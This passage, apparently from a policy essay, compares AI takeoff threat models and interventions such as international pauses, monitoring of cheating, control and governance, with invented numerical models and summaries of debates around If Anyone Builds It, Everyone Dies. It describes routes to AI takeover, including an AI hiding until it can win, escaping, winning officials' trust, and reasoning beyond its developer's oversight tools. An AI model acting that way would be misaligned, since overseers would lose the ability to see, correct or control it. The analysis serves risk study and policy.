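A rule that binds only American companies could let another country overtake them. *Agreements Have a Clock* therefore adds a rival country that is six months behind and initially gets about four fifths of its progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stopped, the rival would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have less and less to copy as the gap closed. At 0.06 percent, the rival would overtake the leader after about 14 months.

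| What the two countries do | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both race | 80% |
| The leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% |

For a 12-month pause, the rival's cooperation lowers the risk by only two percentage points. Cooperation matters mainly because it allows a longer pause. All these figures assume that the danger ends everywhere as soon as one country completes its takeoff, perhaps because its AI protects the world. If the other country's AI stayed dangerous until that country finished too, a 24-month joint pause would leave a 79 percent risk instead of 7 percent. Of the assumptions Gan tests, this one changes the benefit of a joint pause the most.

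The warning-time problem also arises during a joint pause. The capability gap stays the same because nobody's AI is improving, but the time to respond to cheating shrinks. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, so a country that starts cheating later has more of it. A rival that began cheating on the first day would need 12 months to catch up, compared with 8.6 months if it began after a year and 5.7 months if it began after two.

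Less time to respond means that inspectors have to find cheating faster. Gan measures monitoring by the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover an active violation:

monitoring needed = 0.383 ÷ months to catch up

The 0.383 reflects how much a country gains from cheating compared with cooperating. Each country will pay only so much for monitoring, because at some point the cost exceeds the benefit of the agreement. With Gan's figures, neither will pay for more than 0.056 discoveries a month. The required rate reaches that limit when the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months, in month 18.9 of the pause. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring the agreement needs.

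| Change to the assumptions | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months | 19.1 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never holds |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Restarting after a discovery takes two months | 10.9 |
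| The rival has as much computing power as the leader | It never holds |

Takeoff speed seems almost irrelevant here, partly because Gan keeps the initial catch-up time at 12 months in both cases. The cost of monitoring and the growth of computing power make a much larger difference. Gan acknowledges that the values countries place on survival and power are also invented. When Gan replaces the milder risks in this calculation with those from the takeoff model, the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than restart its own programme, so threatening to restart wouldn't deter the rival.

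Plan A's pause lasts five years, far longer than any date in the table. Its policy of sharing research would also make countries more alike, which shortens the agreement's life in Gan's model because a rival with strong research of its own catches up sooner. But in that model, the cheating country secretly runs its entire normal programme. If inspectors had located 99 percent of its chips, it would have a hundredth of the computing power to cheat with. Research speed in Gan's equations rises with the square root of computing power, so the country's own research would go a tenth as fast. The 18.9 months are therefore a poor forecast for Plan A, but they show why a long pause needs cheap monitoring and a limit on new chips.

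### What governments have proposed

Governments' recent proposals ask for much less than a halt, slowdown or cap. On September 29, 2026, the American president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor and set up an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI.

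Gan's model suggests that audits alone would help only moderately. If they led every company to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the risk would fall only from 75 to 54 percent, because companies would use some of the added safety to race faster. If they also followed a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4 percent.

On November 30, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure and independent checks could form the basis for verifying a later limit, but none of the four topics is itself a limit on capability or speed. The timing is also tight, because Kokotajlo's median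 estimate in July was that companies would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028.

Kokotajlo no longer thinks the United States should wait for an international deal. He told Rodriguez and Cox that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. For example, it could require companies to use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 20 percent for research and development. He expects this to slow China too, because Chinese developers build largely on American progress. If he is right, the United States could start before China agrees, but it would still need an agreement before Chinese developers caught up.

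## Which single assumptions change the conclusion

The table gives a verdict on each family of intervention under ten threat models. An asterisk marks a verdict inferred from how the threat model works. The others reflect what the authors call for or reject.

| Threat model | Takeoff | How power changes hands | Technological ceiling | Pivotal act | Monitoring | Control | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
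| *AGI Ruin* | Sudden | One AI escapes and wins from a weak start | Very high | Necessary | Futile* | Futile* | Futile |
| *The Problem* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Fast, though the book's story is slower | AI hides until it can win | Very high | Futile* | Necessary | Futile | Necessary |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | About nine months | AI wins officials' trust, then builds robots | High | Futile* | Necessary* | Optional, later futile | Necessary* |
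| *AI 2040*, Plan A | About a year, slowed to six | Misaligned AI takes over if the deal fails | High | Optional* | Necessary | Necessary | Necessary |
| Christiano's 2026 forecast | Possibly within a year | Agents take over their developer, then the government | High | Futile* | Necessary* | Optional, later futile* | Necessary |
| *What failure looks like* | Several years, with a rapid end | People delegate power to AI | Ordinary automation is enough | Futile* | Optional* | Optional* | Necessary* |
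| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Months to years | One state gains a decisive lead | High | Futile | Necessary | Optional* | Optional* |
| *AI-enabled coups* | Matters mainly for one route of three | A few people command obedient AI | No new physics needed | Futile* | Necessary | Futile* | Necessary |
| Gradual disempowerment | No sudden jump | Institutions stop needing people | Ordinary automation is enough | Futile* | Necessary | Futile* | Necessary |
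| *AI as Normal Technology* | Decades to spread | People keep AI from gaining power | Low | Futile* | Optional* | Necessary | Optional* |

Of the 40 verdicts, 23 are inferred, and another reader might change several of them. The same label can also cover very different interventions. Governance is necessary in seven rows, but in *The Problem* it means a worldwide halt, while in *AI-enabled coups* it means law-following AI and shared access, so the seven rows do not all support a treaty.

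Control is necessary in only two rows, *AI 2040* and *AI as Normal Technology*, which otherwise have little in common. Both assume that AI stays weak enough for limits on it to work. In *AI 2040*, governments keep it that weak for years, while *AI as Normal Technology* assumes that power is hard for an AI to get in the first place.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The race ending of *AI 2027* is a useful starting point because its assumptions are unusually explicit. Each row below changes only one of them. All the verdicts in the changed rows are inferred.

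| Change | Pivotal act | Monitoring | Control | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Futile | Necessary | Optional, later futile | Necessary |
| Takeoff lasts ten years | Futile | Necessary | Necessary | Necessary, but it can start after the first warning |
| The AI obeys a small group of people | Futile | Necessary, aimed at those people | Futile | Necessary |
| The ceiling is low for weapons, robots and persuasion | Futile | Optional | Necessary | Optional |
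| The leading developer can align its AI in time | Optional | Necessary | Optional | Necessary |
| Dangerous AI needs very few chips | Futile | Futile outside known companies | Optional, later futile | Futile |

Takeoff speed changes whether control is necessary, but not whether monitoring and governance are. With a ten-year takeoff, control becomes necessary because OpenBrain would have to live for years with a misaligned AI that could already do serious harm. For monitoring and governance, takeoff speed mainly changes how early they have to be ready.

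Assuming a lower capability ceiling changes three verdicts, but only if the ceiling also limits persuasion. In *AI 2027*, the AI holds political power long before it uses a weapon. If it could still win officials' trust, a low ceiling on weapons and robots might prevent extinction but wouldn't keep people in charge.

A pivotal act becomes necessary only if two assumptions change: the leading developer can align its AI in time, and dangerous AI needs so few chips that governments can't find every project. *AGI Ruin* depends on both, which helps explain why so few other threat models lead to the same recommendation.

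### Does the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* need a fast takeoff?

Yudkowsky and Soares want an immediate, verified halt to large-scale AI development, with international monitoring of anyone who owns more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024. In *More Was Possible*, a review of their book for Asterisk, Clara Collier objects that these rules follow from a very specific set of beliefs, including that AI will jump sharply from subhuman to superhuman. She thinks their claim that humanity gets only one real test is true only if there is such a jump, because continuous progress, even if fairly fast, would give people more than one chance. But Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the jump in two sentences of their introduction and don't defend it.

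Max Harms of MIRI, in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, denies that the book's argument needs a sudden jump in capability. Several of its main claims have nothing to do with speed: superintelligence is possible, its mind would be alien, training can't reliably make it kind, and it would want power. Sable, the AI in the book's story, can't improve itself much until people have already lost. Harms agrees that slower progress would help, but compares the situation to deflecting an asteroid heading for Earth. Engineers know a lot about spacecraft, but they would still get only one attempt. Similarly, studying an AI that tried to take over and failed doesn't give researchers experience with one that could succeed.

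Part of the disagreement comes from the word "fast". *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* separates progress that jumps from progress that is fast but continuous. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents the case for continuity, which is that anyone who can build something impressive could probably have built a slightly less impressive version a little earlier. This makes large jumps unlikely, but progress could still be fast, because the earlier version might come only a week before.

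In the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier later concedes that the book doesn't rely on runaway self-improvement, but maintains that it needs a radical break between the first dangerous AI and earlier systems. In the book's story, an AI called Sable thinks for sixteen hours overnight and produces a workable escape plan. One participant answers that the story attributes this to three technical advances, about as many as separate some real models from their predecessors, and that earlier AIs had already had similar thoughts. Another points out that Sable also starts thinking in a way that its developer's oversight tools can't follow. That detail supports Collier, because people may suddenly lose the ability to see what an AI is doing even if capability rises smoothly.

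Collier also questions the book's certainty. Collier would accept that superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone, a much weaker claim than the book's title makes. There may be a wide range of AIs that outperform human experts but can't take over the world, and what happens in that range depends on how people respond. Biologists told Collier that the bioengineering in takeover stories would need many slow experiments.

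The value of that range depends on how much people can learn from weaker systems. Suppose today's methods have a 95 percent chance of failing on the first AI able to take over, and each lesson that still applies to that AI cuts the remaining chance by a fifth. If people learn eight lessons and all of them still apply, the chance of failure falls to 16 percent. If only two apply, it falls to 61 percent, and if none do, it stays at 95 percent despite the extra time. A slow takeoff therefore weakens the book's conclusion only if lessons carry over, and Harms and Collier disagree about that more than about speed.

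The philosopher William MacAskill also reviewed the book. Mowshowitz writes in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that MacAskill thinks its argument relies on a discontinuity and its proposal distracts from other measures. Rob Bensinger of MIRI took this as advice to governments to sit back. MacAskill rejects that reading in the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He thinks the risk of AI takeover is high, perhaps between 1 and 40 percent, and supports many measures at once, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion.

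MacAskill's best guess is that fully automating AI research would produce three to five years of progress in one year, with a 10 to 20 percent chance of something much larger. But MacAskill doubts that every measure short of a worldwide halt would fail, because roughly human-level AI could help and control could gain time. After learning more about MacAskill's views, Bensinger said that agreement on monitoring computing power and on having the option to slow down mattered far more than whether the risk was more like 20 to 50 percent or something worse.

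Gary Marcus, another reviewer, thinks a superintelligence could beat humanity but wouldn't necessarily do so. Mowshowitz argues that a large chance of losing is already enough reason not to build it. The case for a halt can therefore hold even if extinction isn't nearly certain, provided no less drastic measure would reduce the risk enough. The book's warning doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. Its claim that no other plan can work depends on a stronger assumption, that people will learn too little from weaker systems however long they study them.

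### Kokotajlo, Erdil and a 10 percent threshold

In the discussion that Patel hosted in November 2026, Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, traces most of the disagreement with Kokotajlo to whether AI with a fixed supply of chips and roughly fixed data could improve itself enough to make perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil puts the chance of this happening within three years at 10 to 20 percent, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent.

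They agree on more policy than you would expect from these numbers. Both want a workable plan, and both think the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty may be necessary. Besides speed, they disagree about how AIs that vastly outnumber and outthink people would treat them, and whether today's AIs mostly seeming nice is good evidence of this.

Whether their forecasts should lead to different advice depends on a measure's costs and benefits. Suppose a measure costs 1 unit and averts an expected loss of 10 units, but only if takeoff is fast. It is worth taking if the chance of a fast takeoff is above 10 percent. The expected net gain is 2 − 1 = 1 at 20 percent and 5 − 1 = 4 at 50 percent, so both forecasts justify the measure, though the bottom of Erdil's range only breaks even. If two people with these forecasts still disagree, they must differ about what the measure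 costs, how well it works or when to use it.

A measure with a downside of 3 units has a threshold of 30 percent, so someone who forecasts 50 percent should take it and someone who forecasts 20 percent should not. Better evidence about takeoff is therefore most useful for decisions about measures with large downsides, such as a long halt, and much less useful for those with small ones.

Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. The objection in the episode's subtitle, that people still wouldn't understand what is at stake, fits this view. It is about whether a pause would work and when it should happen.

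Suppose the 1-unit measure is a pause. A government could pause now, or wait and pause only if it sees clear evidence of a fast takeoff. Waiting does no harm if takeoff is slow, but if takeoff is fast, the evidence may come too late. The table shows how likely timely evidence must be for waiting to be the better choice.

| Chance of a fast takeoff | A pause now averts 10 | A pause now averts only 5 |
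|---|---|---|
| 20% | Above 56% | Any chance at all |
| 50% | Above 89% | Above 33% |

The last column assumes that an early pause loses half its value because people don't support it, while a later one keeps its full value. On that assumption, even someone who gives a fast takeoff a 50 percent chance should wait if the evidence has a better than one-in-three chance of arriving in time. If an early pause works as well as a late one, the same person should wait only if timely evidence is almost guaranteed.

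Public understanding therefore matters at least as much here as the forecast. Kokotajlo thinks that companies will probably fully automate AI research in 2027 or soon after, and that people will then probably lose control within a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially. That leaves little time for a clear warning, so counting on one is risky. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which leaves more time to build support. But waiting makes sense only if governments use the time to prepare, since otherwise they may be unable to pause when the evidence arrives.

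### Noah Smith's question

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) complains that nearly every discussion of AI safety he comes across is about self-improving AI and whether to slow down to prevent an intelligence explosion. He increasingly doubts that this is the right discussion to have.

The debate Smith describes is unsettled and could remain so for a long time, which would delay any policy that had to wait for it to end. In September 2026, Ramez Naam argued on Smith's blog that AI could automate only short pieces of research, that returns were diminishing and that there was no sign of acceleration. METR's November findings have made the last point out of date. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but find that each further unit of progress costs more. On the other side, Patel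 argues that AI research resembles mathematics, because people can check the results and give AI thousands of rounds of practice.

An intelligence explosion might not matter much, for two reasons. AI could do great harm without one, or one could happen inside a company's computers without giving the AI much power outside them. The first possibility is realistic, because the scenario in *What failure looks like*, gradual disempowerment, and two of the three routes to a coup don't require an explosion. A government that prepared only for self-improving AI would miss these threats, and it might wrongly relax if it concluded that no explosion was coming.

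The second possibility depends on the technological ceiling. Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument would hold however fast AI methods improved. But slow factories would not stop a clever AI from gaining some power immediately by hacking, or from gaining power by advising officials, as the AI does in *AI 2027*.

Smith's doubt goes too far on timing. The regulator in the earlier example, who needs six months to enforce an order, has time to spare if progress is twice as fast as before but is more than three months late if it is ten times as fast. It is reasonable to choose many safety measures without knowing whether an explosion will happen, but setting deadlines for them requires some view about its speed.

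The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) makes a similar distinction in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. Williams is sceptical of imminent superintelligence but thinks the best sceptical arguments concern the speed and scale of AI progress, not its direction. Williams considers none of these arguments conclusive, so the chance that they are wrong should weigh heavily in collective decisions. The recent record gives sceptics some reason for caution. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong track records gave AI only a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year.

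### Measures that help under most assumptions

Monitoring is useful in nine of the ten threat models, although people have to monitor different things. Reports on how much research AI does would reveal an approaching intelligence explosion. Inspectors who check those reports could also check whether a company's leaders were keeping the best models for themselves. The reports would also show which assumptions are turning out to be true, which would make later decisions easier.

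Protecting model weights helps prevent both theft by people and escape by an AI, and requiring several people to approve changes to a model makes a hidden loyalty harder to plant. Better software security, clean air and screened DNA orders would be worth having even if nobody built a superintelligence. Emergency plans take little work to write, and a government needs them most if it has misjudged takeoff.

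Some of these measures could still do harm under particular threat models. Delaney points out that very strong security would weaken deterrence by sabotage. An authority with the power to shut down data centres could misuse it in a coup. A measure's usefulness under most assumptions is therefore a reason to start with it, but its details still need checking against those threat models.

RAND has proposed a "Freedom of Action" strategy to keep the United States' options open. According to *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), the strategy includes tools for seeing what AI developers at home and abroad can do, technology for verifying future agreements, and "break-glass" plans for a crisis. RAND also wants to secure an American geopolitical advantage. That aim could undermine the others, because China has less reason to accept inspections from a country that says it is trying to stay ahead. Verification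 tools would serve either aim, so they are a safer investment than measures that help only in a race.

The cost of even a modest-sounding rule can be disputed. Collier writes that people in mainstream AI safety consider the book's eight-chip threshold unworkable and ruinous for the global economy. Harms replies that eight of these chips cost more than $200,000, that few people own that many, and that existing AI services could continue under a halt. Harms accepts that the world would miss out on some growth. That would be a real loss if later models were safe, but not an economic collapse.

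### Preparing for the wrong world

Every policy causes some loss if its assumptions are wrong. Suppose a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, and a government can order an immediate halt, invest only in resilience, or build the means to monitor and halt AI without using them yet. The invented figures below combine the loss each policy itself causes with the risk that remains.

| Policy | Loss if takeoff is fast | Loss if takeoff is slow | Expected loss at a 20% chance of fast takeoff | Expected loss at a 50% chance |
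|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate halt | 35 | 15 | 19 | 25 |
| Build the means to halt | 49 | 9 | 17 | 29 |
| Resilience only | 81 | 7 | 22 | 44 |

With these numbers, resilience alone is best if the chance of a fast takeoff is below about 6 percent, building the means to halt is best between there and 30 percent, and an immediate halt is best above that. At 50 percent, building the means to halt is worse than an immediate halt only because the government might use its new powers too late. If the government could act quickly enough to reduce the loss in a fast takeoff from 49 to 35, building the means to halt would be better than an immediate halt at any probability below 100 percent. Rehearsing an emergency shutdown could therefore be more useful than another year of debate about the forecast.

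A halt that proves unnecessary could do harm beyond delayed medicines and lost growth. MacAskill worries that governments might centralise AI development to prevent AI takeover and so make a human takeover easier. Extreme proposals can also put off potential supporters. MacAskill describes someone who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety but thought the whole field wanted to stop AI development, and considered this a dumb idea. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly reply that people who think only a halt will work should say so, and that moderate proposals attract money partly because they require less.

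Preparing for a slow takeoff that turns out to be fast does harm that is harder to reverse. Governments may still be writing rules when they lose the ability to enforce them, and nobody can recall open models. MacAskill tentatively leaned towards the view that faster AI progress now would be mildly good, because an intelligence explosion that began with fewer chips would be slower and people would recognise the danger earlier. If that is wrong, speeding up just leaves less time to prepare. MacAskill has gone back and forth on the question, so this view is a poor basis for an irreversible policy.

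Governments can limit the damage from a wrong guess about takeoff speed by making restrictions easy to both impose and lift. For example, a law could let regulators stop dangerous training runs for six months, with a vote required to renew each order. Regulators would already have the power to act if takeoff proved fast, and the restrictions would lapse if it proved slow.
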